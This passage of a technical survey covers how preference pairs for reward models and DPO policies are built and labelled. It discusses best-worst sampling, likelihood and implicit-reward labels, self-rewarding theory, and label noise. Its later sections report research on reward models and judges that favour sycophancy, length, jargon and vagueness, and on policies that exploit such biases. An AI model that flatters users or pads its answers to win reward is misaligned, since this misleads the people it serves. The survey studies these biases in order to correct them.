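The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting. Policies trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses had the lowest training loss but not the best win rates. The researchers argue that extreme scores make the gap in the DPO loss so large that the policy can learn little more from the pair. But that gap comes from the policy's probabilities and does not include ArmoRM's scores. It starts at zero for every pair because the policy starts out identical to the reference model. Their argument therefore also assumes that the policy quickly learns to separate the two responses in a pair when their ArmoRM scores are very different, which the low training loss suggests it does.

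Their practical rule is to take the best of all the samples as the preferred response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They present the worst of five as a substitute for $\mu - 2\sigma$. For normally distributed scores, it would lie only $1.2\sigma$ below the mean on average, but judging by the table, this seems to make little difference. Under this rule, all four models improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, apart from a small drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. Results also improved up to a plateau in a test with another reward model, from the Skywork family.

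The benefit is modest for the amount of sampling. With 400 samples and the rejected response near $\mu - 2\sigma$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1%, about 4 points above the researchers' own five-sample run. But the SimPO paper had already reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five samples.

The poor results for close pairs seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, whose policy improved when they narrowed the contrast. But that policy had already learned from wider contrasts, whereas each of Xiao and colleagues' policies trained on one kind of pair from the start. Xu and colleagues' narrower pairs may also still have differed clearly in quality, since the model wrote one response to deserve 7 out of 10 and the other to deserve 10.

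### One pair, two kinds of learner

West-of-N improved reward models up to N = 64, while best-worst pairs stopped helping one of the DPO policies somewhere between 20 and 60 samples. These results are compatible because a reward model and a policy use a pair differently. A reward model only has to give the worst response a low score, and a very bad example can help anchor the bottom of its scale. DPO changes how likely the policy is to write each response. If the policy produces a kind of failure once in 400 attempts, making that failure rarer hardly changes its usual answers. The policy regularly writes responses one or two standard deviations below the mean, so avoiding those makes a visible difference.

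The training data also differed. Half of the pairs in Pace and colleagues' mixture came from people and included close comparisons, whereas Xiao and colleagues trained only on constructed pairs, so their policies could learn little about small differences when those pairs were all extreme. The test probably favoured West-of-N too. To pick the best of 64 responses, a reward model has to identify the policy's best outputs, and every West-of-N pair contains an example of one.

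These differences make the two results compatible, but they do not show that reward models are immune to the problem. West-of-N's experiments stopped at 64 samples, and the normal-error example implies that the lead in error keeps growing beyond that. A direct test would train reward models on each of Xiao and colleagues' combinations and measure their accuracy and their best-of-N picks. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies theoretically which reward function a model learns from pairs built by best-of-N sampling. According to the paper, earlier work had mostly studied how such sampling affects responses and policies, and had left its effect on the learned reward open.

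## Choosing the winner by likelihood

West-of-N needs a base model that has already learned to compare responses. A policy also assigns a probability to every token it reads or writes, and several methods use these probabilities to choose the winner of a pair. Researchers use "likelihood" for at least three quantities, which differ in how much computation they need and how closely they relate to preferences.

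### Three quantities with one name

The simplest is the log-probability of the response itself, which is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th one. Some methods divide the sum by the number of tokens, $|y|$. Computing either version takes one pass of the model over the prompt and response and doesn't require generating text.

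The second quantity is the probability of the word "Yes". The developer shows the model the prompt and one response, asks whether the response is good, and reads off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The score is

$$s(x,y) = \frac{p_{\text{Yes}}}{p_{\text{Yes}} + p_{\text{No}}}.$$

This also takes one pass per response. It is closer to a one-word written judgement than to the first quantity, since a model can output "Yes" about text that it would almost never generate.

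The third is the implicit reward of a policy trained with DPO,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. It takes a pass through each of the two models, and the developer first needs preference pairs to train the policy, because the implicit reward is zero until then.

### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" Response A is "Canberra." and response B is "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The probabilities below are invented, and each word or full stop counts as one token.

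| Response | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Average of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.60 | −2.12 | −1.06 |
| B | 0.50, 0.90, 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.15, 0.90 | −2.84 | −0.41 |

A has the higher summed log-probability, but B has the higher average. The model gives "Sydney" a probability of only 15%, but the predictable words around it raise B's average. Choosing by the sum selects the correct answer here partly because A is short, and could just as easily select a short wrong answer over a long correct one. If both responses used the longer sentence, and the model gave "Canberra" 80% where "Sydney" has 15%, both rules would choose Canberra. Log-probability is a fair way to compare two claims when the wording is otherwise the same, which is rarely true of two sampled responses.

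The other two quantities can be computed for the same pair. If the model assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, A wins. For the implicit reward, suppose the reference model's log-probabilities are −2.60 for A and −2.70 for B, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A then scores 0.048 and B scores −0.014, so A wins again, but the gap implies only a 51.5% chance that people prefer it. B's extra words lower its probability under both models, so most of their effect on the implicit reward cancels.

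### Why a probable response need not be a good one

As in the earlier example about sugar, a common myth can be more probable than the truth. A model also divides probability among different wordings of the same answer. If it could phrase the correct answer in 20 ways, each with a probability of 3%, and the wrong answer in one way with a probability of 10%, it would answer correctly 60% of the time. Yet the wrong answer would have a higher log-probability than any single wording of the correct one.

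Preference training does not solve this. The exact solution of the RLHF objective, from the first section, can be rearranged as

$$\beta \log \pi(y \mid x) = r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

The policy's log-probability therefore mixes the reward with how probable the response was before preference training. With $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 50 between the reference log-probabilities of two long responses has the same effect as a reward gap of 5, while a gap of 1 already means that 73% of people prefer the higher-reward response. The implicit reward removes this effect by subtracting the reference log-probability term. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) shows that when text is sampled from a preference-trained model, samples with a higher average reward have a lower average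 log-likelihood under the model before that training.

Log-probability can be a valid reward under some conditions. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suppose that a person has an implicit probability distribution over responses and chooses between any two in proportion to their probabilities. This is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model. If a developer defines the reward as $\log \pi$ and fits it perfectly to such choices, with every possible pair represented, $\pi$ becomes equal to the person's distribution, so its log-probabilities rank responses as the person would. This requires fitting the model to human comparisons, whereas ordinary pretraining fits it to the frequency of texts. Dumoulin and colleagues also show that the result can be a badly tuned policy when people choose by a different rule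 than the model assumes.

Pace and colleagues used summed log-probability only to filter pairs, and used their base model to choose the winner. Likelihood labels did poorly in a three-way test described in a later section.

Another option is to cancel familiarity with prompts instead of training. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* scores a response by how much more probable it is after a prompt that encourages some quality, such as harmlessness, than after one that discourages it:

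$$\log \pi(y \mid x, p_+) - \log \pi(y \mid x, p_-).$$

Like the implicit reward, this score is a difference between two log-probabilities. Both come from one model, so the developer needs no preference pairs to start. The derivation treats the ratio of the two probabilities as a measure of preference, and any term that depends only on the question cancels when the method compares two responses. How well the method works depends on whether the model responds to the two prompts as the developer intends.

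### Asking the model for a "Yes"

Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) use the probability of "Yes" in their method, Implicit Preference Optimization (*IPO*). (Identity Preference Optimization, an older training loss, has the same abbreviation.) They wrote separate questions for chat, code, mathematics and safety. For code, the model has to say whether a program is correct, functional and in line with the request. In one example, a correct Fibonacci function got a "Yes" probability of 0.67 and a faulty one got 0.35.

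They tested this on RewardBench and compared it with the five-point scoring prompt used in self-rewarding. The table gives the unweighted average over the four categories. The column for base models, which have had no instruction tuning, comes from averaging the published subset scores in the same way.

| Model | Base, "Yes" | Instruction-tuned, "Yes" | Instruction-tuned, score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
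| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.1% | 71.5% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.3% | 76.9% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.9% | 69.1% | 31.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.6% | 78.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.8% | 68.5% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.0% | 77.7% | 49.8% |

Instruction tuning improved the average for all six models. The larger model scored higher within Llama 3.2 and within Qwen2.5, but the older Llama 3 8B scored lower than both smaller Llama models, so size did not help as consistently as Garg and colleagues suggest. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 82.6%, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model, averages 88.2% by the same calculation. A Qwen model specialised for code did about as well as the Skywork model, while models fine-tuned for mathematics did worse than general ones. Garg and colleagues suspect that training to write long solutions had made the mathematics models worse at giving a bare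 yes or no.

Five-point scores are not necessarily worse than guessing, despite the low figures in the last column, because ties are common on that scale and the test counts each one as a failure. With GPT-4o mini, scoring out of 5 reached 54.4%, but asking the model to choose between the two responses reached 80.9%, close to the 82.6% for "Yes" probabilities. Much of the advantage of "Yes" probabilities therefore seems to come from having few ties. They also avoid position bias, because the model sees only one response at a time, and a general tendency to answer "Yes" does no harm if it raises every score equally.

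Other details suggest that the RewardBench figures are too high. Garg and colleagues chose each question by testing candidates on 50 RewardBench examples per category with the 1-billion-parameter Llama, which probably raises that model's scores in particular. The mathematics scores are also suspicious. The base version of Llama 3.2 1B chose the correct solution only 23.5% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 88.1%, while both versions of the 3B model scored 98.2%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a score far below that suggests that the correct and incorrect solutions differ in some superficial way that makes some models more likely to answer "Yes" and others "No". On RM-Bench, a benchmark with subtler differences between responses, the instruction-tuned 3B model scored 48.5% in mathematics and none of the general language models exceeded 58.2%, compared with 64.7% for Skywork.

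### Policies trained on "Yes" labels

Garg and colleagues then used the labels to train policies with DPO. They took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, sampled four responses to each, and paired the response with the highest "Yes" probability with the one with the lowest. For comparison, they also labeled responses using the self-rewarding prompt and the Skywork reward model. The table gives each policy's average over five benchmarks, with 500 questions from each.

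| Source of labels | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 50.8 | 7.8 |
| Score out of 5 | 48.0 | 5.9 |
| "Yes" probability | 54.4 | 13.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 53.1 | 14.9 |

The paper reports an average of 53.5 for the untrained Mistral, but that average leaves out one of the five benchmarks, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact formatting instructions. Averaged over all five, "Yes" labels improved Mistral by 3.5 points.

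The "Yes" labels and the Skywork reward model's labels gave overall results too close to rank, since each policy comes from a single run and each benchmark score, based on 500 questions, is uncertain by about 2 points. Their effects differed by benchmark, however. Skywork's labels lowered Mistral's IFEval score from 40.1 to 31.7, while "Yes" labels left it at 39.2. On the two tests of factual knowledge, ARC-Easy and MMLU, Skywork's labels gave scores about 3 points higher. For the small Llama, about nine tenths of the gain from "Yes" labels came from ARC-Easy. Supervised fine-tuning had lowered its score on that benchmark, and Garg and colleagues say the fine-tuned model tended to repeat itself, so training on the new pairs may mainly have reduced this repetition.

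These results concern policies. Garg and colleagues did not train a reward model on their labels, although a developer could train one with the usual loss.

### Spreading a few labels with implicit rewards

*Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts with 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of UltraFeedback, and trains a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on them with DPO. The resulting policy samples two responses to each new prompt, and the one with the higher implicit reward is labelled as preferred. The policy is then trained on these pairs, and the process repeats, using 8,000 new prompts in the first round, 20,000 in the second and 30,000 in the third. The implicit reward always uses the model from before any preference training as its reference, so the labels reflect everything the policy has learned since then, including mistakes from earlier rounds.

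The method keeps doubtful pairs but softens their labels. During training, it applies the soft-label loss from *Constitutional AI* to the pairs on which the policy is least confident, using a fixed target (such as 90% for the assigned label) instead of a judge's probability.

Kim and colleagues find the doubtful pairs by imitating a more strongly trained policy instead of relying on the policy's own confidence. They extend the policy's change from the reference model a little further in the same direction, which requires no extra passes. This is less independent than a second opinion would be, because the extension mostly multiplies all the gaps in implicit reward by the same factor, which would not change which pairs are the least confident. The order can change only because the method has to rescale the probabilities at every token.

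The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.6% for the initial model to 15.4%, and its MT-Bench score rose from 6.38 to 6.94. The policy also beat others trained in the same iterative way on labels from a judge or from PairRM. Training for those policies did not treat doubtful pairs specially, so the advantage may not come entirely from the labels. The 2,000 seed pairs use UltraFeedback's ratings, which come from GPT-4, although Kim and colleagues describe the pairs as human-labelled. The experiment therefore shows how much a policy can improve starting from a small number of GPT-4 labels.

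### DICE and its length correction

DICE, a method from Chen and colleagues, starts from a policy already trained with a full round of DPO. It samples 16 responses to each prompt and pairs the response that has the highest implicit reward with the one that has the lowest. After the first round, the reference is the policy from one round earlier, so the labels depend on how the latest round changed the policy. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one and two rounds.

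| Training pairs | Zephyr 7B (12.7% at the start) | Llama 3 8B (18.2% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs again | 13.4%, then 5.0% | 20.2%, then 21.0% |
| New pairs, scored by the policy as judge | 15.4%, then 14.1% | 20.3%, then 21.8% |
| New pairs, labelled by DICE, plus original pairs | 19.0%, then 20.7% | 25.1%, then 27.6% |

DICE did best on AlpacaEval 2 with both models, though the researchers also used that benchmark to tune training settings for every method. On Arena-Hard, the Llama policy's score rose from 22.3% to 39.1% with DICE and to 28.0% with the judge. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

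Most of the gain depended on correcting for length. Without a correction, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty,

$$\hat r(x,y) - \alpha |y|,$$

where $|y|$ is now the number of characters. They search for the $\alpha$ that brings the average difference in length closest to zero. In the Zephyr experiment this was 0.023, which reduced the difference to −21 characters. At that setting, a response 100 characters longer than another needs an implicit reward 2.3 higher to beat it. They find $\alpha$ before training, so they do not have to train a policy for every value they try.

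The next table shows the effect on Zephyr after one round of training on new pairs alone.

| Length penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| $\alpha = 0.023$ | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| $\alpha = 0.046$ | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |

Without the penalty, the policy barely improved on its starting point of 12.7%. Doubling the penalty made responses so short that the ordinary win rate fell below the initial 10.7%.

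Chen and colleagues attribute the length bias to human labellers who favour long responses. That is unlikely to be the whole cause here, because their analysis found almost no length difference between the preferred and rejected responses in UltraFeedback, the dataset behind both starting policies. Another possible explanation is that the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. The average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the tokens that the policy might sample at a given point is the divergence between the two models at that point, which is never negative. Each further token of the policy's own text therefore adds to the implicit reward on average. If the average is 0.05 per token and $\beta$ is 0.1, 200 extra tokens add 1 to the reward, whatever their content.

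### Do implicit rewards make better labels?

Chen and colleagues also tested the labels directly, which is rare in this literature. They measured how often several labellers agreed with GPT-4o on 500 pairs of responses written by Zephyr. The implicit reward agreed on 69.8% of pairs. A conventional reward model, trained from the same base model on the same 60,000 preference pairs, agreed on 62.4%, and an outside reward model trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%.

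The test favoured the implicit reward, because the 500 pairs came from DICE's training set. DICE had chosen each pair for the large gap between its two length-corrected implicit rewards, and a labeller is most reliable when its scores for the two responses are far apart. The other reward models may have given similar scores to the two responses in many of these pairs. Random pairs of Zephyr's responses would have made a fairer test.

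Other work has found that implicit rewards are usually less accurate than conventional reward models, which compute a score from a language model's internal state. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on UltraFeedback from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The conventional models were usually more accurate on ordinary test pairs and on paraphrased or translated pairs, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the test pairs were about mathematics or code.

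Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, so having to learn both does not explain why implicit rewards do worse. An implicit reward can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so if the correct responses began with a total probability of $10^{-30}$, the policy would still practically never write one. They confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a route through a graph visiting every point once. A 1-billion-parameter model's implicit reward scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the conventional reward model, but the model could not write a single correct route.

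Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on particular tokens than conventional rewards do. Training raises the probability of the exact words in a preferred response, which may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. After training on "Canberra." as a preferred response, for instance, an implicit reward might still score "It's Canberra, not Sydney" poorly. A conventional reward model can raise the rewards of both responses together if its internal states for them are similar. Razin and colleagues also tested reward models that use the probability of "Yes" as their score, and found that these behaved like conventional ones.

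This weakness matters for augmentation because newly sampled responses often say familiar things in new words. A developer with enough seed data to train both kinds could hold back some labelled pairs, preferably of the policy's own responses, and see which kind labels them better.

### When the judge and the implicit reward disagree

A policy trained by self-rewarding can rank the responses in each pair by the scores it gives as a judge or by the implicit reward from its DPO training. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the two rankings over three rounds of self-rewarding with Mistral 7B. The rankings disagreed on 49.5% of newly generated pairs in the first round, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third.

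Two labellers choosing at random would disagree about as often. If the two labellers are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$, and their errors are independent, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement is $(2a-1)(2b-1)$. This is zero only if at least one of them is no better than chance. The judge is more likely to be the one at chance. After Zhou and colleagues excluded ties, it was right on only about 50% of pairs on RewardBench, and the implicit reward did better.

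The implicit reward and the current judge also disagreed on 48% to 50% of the pairs from the previous round, on which the policy had already trained. An implicit reward usually reproduces the labels it was trained on, so most of these disagreements were cases where the judge's new label differed from its earlier one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judge might have improved, but its accuracy was near 50%, so noise is a simpler explanation.

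The policies' results are consistent with this. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 started and ended at 10.7% with judge labels. It rose from 10.7% to 14.2% with implicit-reward labels and from 10.2% to 15.9% with labels from a Skywork reward model.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the two labellers to agree. At every training step, their method computes a preference probability from each labeller. The judge's probability is an average over two prompts and both orders of the responses. An extra loss pulls the two probabilities together when at least one labeller is more than 70% confident, and DPO uses only the pairs on which the labellers agree. This raised the win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%.

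Agreement is a useful filter if both labellers are better than chance and make different mistakes. If one is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent, they agree on 54% of pairs and are right on 78% of those. On RewardBench, accuracy on the agreed pairs was higher when the labellers were trained to agree than when they were not. The training apparently did not make the filter less useful there, although it could have done so by teaching one labeller the other's mistakes.

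Consistency accounts for only part of the improvement. The last round starts from 18.5%. When the researchers repeated it without the extra loss, the policy reached 22.7%. With the loss but without the filter, it reached 22.4%. The full method also corrected for length and used a judge that compares responses, whereas the self-rewarding baseline scored them one at a time.

### What "Why Self-Rewarding Works" proves

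Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer what they call the first rigorous guarantees for self-rewarding over several rounds. Their reward is the first quantity in this section, the response's own log-probability:

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

The theory therefore does not cover the written judgements used by Yuan and colleagues, or "Yes" probabilities. It also assumes that training uses the size of the difference between two rewards, but ordinary preference pairs record only which response won.

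The effect of this reward follows from the RLHF solution. With $\beta$ as the weight of the divergence penalty, multiplying the current policy's probabilities by $e^{r_t/\beta}$ gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

Each round makes the most probable response more probable. Suppose a weak model answers the question about Australia with "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40%. If $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, so "Sydney" rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

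The main theorem bounds how often this process fails to concentrate. Let $y_T^*(x)$ be the most probable response to prompt $x$ after $T$ rounds, with $n$ sampled pairs in each round. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts for which that response has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{where } A = c^{-1/2} \text{ and } B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

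Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the top response has for any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The constant $\kappa_0$ is the average, over prompts, of the reciprocal of the initial model's probability for its top response, so it is large for a model that spreads its probability widely. The theorem also assumes that the class of models under study contains the ideal solution to each round's objective.

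Any number of further rounds of self-rewarding can improve Fu and colleagues' bound by at most a factor of two. They emphasise that $B_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, but $B_T$ is never larger than $A$, because $c$ is a minimum that includes the initial model and so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. A widely spread initial model has a small $c$, which keeps $A$ large however long training continues. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start, but their definitions support much less than that.

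The guarantee also covers only the model's confidence in its most probable response, which may be wrong, as in the "Sydney" example. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds do not aim to match any external preference. Concentrating probability on the most probable response helps when that response is already good, which is more plausible for problems with short, checkable answers. Fu and colleagues also cite 2025 experiments on reasoning tasks in which raw log-probability did better as a reward than trained reward models.

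For long responses, the bound gives little information even about confidence. If a 300-token response has an average probability of about 0.9 per token, its total probability is about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. With $c$ that small, the bound is useful only if $n$ is well above 50 trillion.

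## How labelling errors and biases pass into the reward model

When a reward model labels its own training pairs, the labels add no information about preferences beyond what the seed data and the pretrained model already contain. Such labels have still improved reward models. This is possible because one round of training on a small dataset rarely uses all of that information, and further training can use more of it. However, training on these labels can also make the model's labelling mistakes part of the reward.

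### Where a gain can come from

New pairs may help the reward model by covering the kind of response the policy writes, which the human pairs may lack. Pace and colleagues found that adding random pairs of such responses did not help, so coverage alone was not enough. Pairing the best of N with a random one improved best-of-64 picks, so coverage may begin to help once the labels are reliable enough.

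Discarding doubtful pairs is another possible explanation. Pace and colleagues' results with a confidence filter are fairly direct evidence for it, because the labeller and policy stayed the same. Other experiments suggest that a model's preference can be a better label than the recorded one. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports that the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made a reward model less accurate, and that swapping their labels improved it. *RLTHF* (2025) swapped the human labels that differed from a model's, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. Policies trained with DPO on the swapped labels improved more than policies trained on the originals.

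Cleaner labels of this kind could also explain SER's result on StackOverflow, but not how a reward model could beat the model that did the labelling.

The labeller may also be stronger than the reward model trained on its labels, as West-of-N's pairwise model was on TL;DR. A stronger outside model also adds new information. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a critique of RLAIF that many of the reported gains may come from using a much stronger model to give feedback, and that fine-tuning on that model's responses could do better than the full procedure.

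The clearest support for the hidden-knowledge hypothesis comes from work on policies. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B-Instruct on facts that it could not recall at first and did not see during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on other facts raised its recall of the test facts from 0% to 10.1%. Recall reached only 0.96% after fine-tuning on supplied answers to the same training questions, and 2.40% after fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The test facts must already have been in the model. But the training relied on known correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward model's own labels can draw out such knowledge. SER comes closer to testing this, but it lacks a control for the amount of training.

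The human pairs that remain in the mixture might also explain the improvement. In the DICE experiments with Zephyr, the policy's length-controlled win rate after one round was 19.0% with the original pairs mixed in and 18.9% without them, while more training on the original pairs alone gave 13.4%. The new pairs therefore produced nearly all of the first-round gain. The comparison is rough because these results are for a policy rather than a reward model, and the original labels came from GPT-4 rather than people. For a reward model, the human pairs may matter more as a check on its errors than as a source of improvement.

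### Random errors keep the order

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and something then swaps each label with probability $e$, whatever the responses say. The recorded label favours A either because people preferred A and the label survived, or because they preferred B and the label was swapped:

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $e = 0.2$, the recorded preference is 0.68. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

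$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right),$$

so A remains the favourite as long as $e$ is below one half. The errors make the preference weaker, and the developer needs more pairs to detect it. The last column of the table shows how many times more pairs it takes to measure a nearly even preference with the same precision, which is $1/(1-2e)^2$.

| Share of labels swapped | Recorded preference when $p = 0.8$ | Reward gap that fits it | Pairs needed |
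|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.49 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 25 |

The swaps also make the preferences slightly inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A beats B, and B beats C, each with a true probability of 0.8. With 20% of labels swapped, the score gap fitted to each pair is about 0.75, which implies a gap of 1.51 between A and C. But the recorded preference for A over C corresponds to a gap of only 1.18. No set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly, although the fitted scores still rank A above B and B above C.

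Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels are consistent with this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found reward models fairly robust to swapping 30% of the labels, although their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, stayed above 61% accuracy on HH-RLHF with up to 30% of labels swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. With 10% swapped, accuracy dropped by 0.9 points, but the model's choice changed on 11% of pairs. Some of those changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

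*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with arbitrary ones instead of swapping them. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were arbitrary and to 75.7% when half were. An arbitrary label is often right by chance, so this method makes fewer labels wrong than swapping the same share would.

Accuracy does not show that the gaps between rewards have shrunk, but reinforcement learning depends on those gaps. Halving every gap cuts the reward variance to a quarter, which raises Razin and colleagues' lower bound on training time by a factor of about 1.6 unless the developer rescales the rewards.

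A developer who knows the swap rate can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of the DPO loss that does this, and the same formula works for a reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. When the corrected loss is averaged over the random swaps, the reversed terms cancel and the ordinary loss on correct labels remains. The developer could estimate $e$ by running the labeller on seed pairs it was not trained on. But the correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which is rarely true of a pseudo-labeller's labels.

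### Systematic errors become part of the reward

The same labeller tends to make the same mistake on similar responses. Suppose its score is the true reward $r$ plus a bonus of $b$ for every 100 words of length $\ell$. If it assigns labels with the matching Bradley-Terry probabilities, the loss is lowest when the new reward model's gap is

$$\Delta r + b\,\Delta \ell.$$

The reward model therefore learns the length bonus as if it were part of the preference. With $b = 1$ and two equally good responses, one 100 words longer, the longer response wins 73% of the time. Its share of wins will usually be within 9 points of 73% in 100 such pairs, and within 1 point in 10,000. Adding pairs therefore brings the estimate closer to 73% rather than to the correct 50%.

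Hard pseudo-labels strengthen the bias. A labeller that always marks the higher-scored response as preferred turns the 73% into 100%, and the loss then keeps widening the gap between the two scores. Soft labels at least keep the bias at its original strength.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about human raters whose condition while labelling pushes their judgements in one direction. In its example, the bias moves a preference from 0.50 to 0.53, a reward gap of 0.12. A bias this small is hard to see in any one pair, but a policy trained against the reward can make it more visible by adding the favoured feature to its responses.

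*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested label swaps whose probability depended on the responses. As swaps became more common, the accuracy of the policies' implicit rewards fell fastest with ordinary DPO and SimPO. It fell less with methods designed for random noise, and least with a method that learned to predict which labels were likely to be wrong, partly from the length of the responses. Such a method can help when a feature predicts the errors, but it needs some way to distinguish a biased label from a real preference for that feature.

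Written instructions may not prevent such biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each listed behaviour its own coefficient. The researchers had Google's model Gemma choose between responses according to the constitution of Anthropic's Claude, then fitted the reward model to those choices. Sycophancy received a positive coefficient even though the constitution discourages it. To fix this, the researchers forbid positive coefficients for undesirable behaviours and negative ones for desirable behaviours, which left their other results qualitatively similar. This fix works only for listed behaviours, and most reward models have no such coefficients.

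The pretrained model can also introduce bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between public reward models built on different base models. The base models' log-probabilities showed the same patterns. In *Aligning to Illusions*, even a reward model trained on pure noise ordered responses by length. Filtering out every bad label can therefore still leave a bias in the reward model.

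### What reward models like too much

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured five such preferences: for length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They tested four reward models trained on the same Skywork preference data and three language models acting as judges. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite responses to 100 questions, one per question, to contain more of the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote each result back into a plain version, so that both responses in the pair had been rewritten. Three people compared the two versions, and the majority decided.

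On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. The figure was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only 12.6% for lists, which people liked too. The judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because even an ideal reward model would often differ from a majority of three people when opinion is evenly split. But even splits alone cannot explain a rate above 50%, which implies that the model tends to choose the response people like less.

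Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response in a pair used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The researchers argue that reward models turn slight preferences in the training data into strong ones. This is plausible, but all four models were trained on the same data, so the comparison cannot separate the data's influence from that of the pretrained models.

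Their remedy was counterfactual data augmentation, a form of text-space augmentation. They started from a labelled pair in which neither response had the unwanted feature. GPT-4o then added the feature to the rejected response, and the original preferred response remained the winner. For the question about sugar and hyperactivity, the new rejected response might repeat the myth and also praise the user for asking an insightful question. The researchers fine-tuned the reward models on a mixture of these new pairs and ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

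Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

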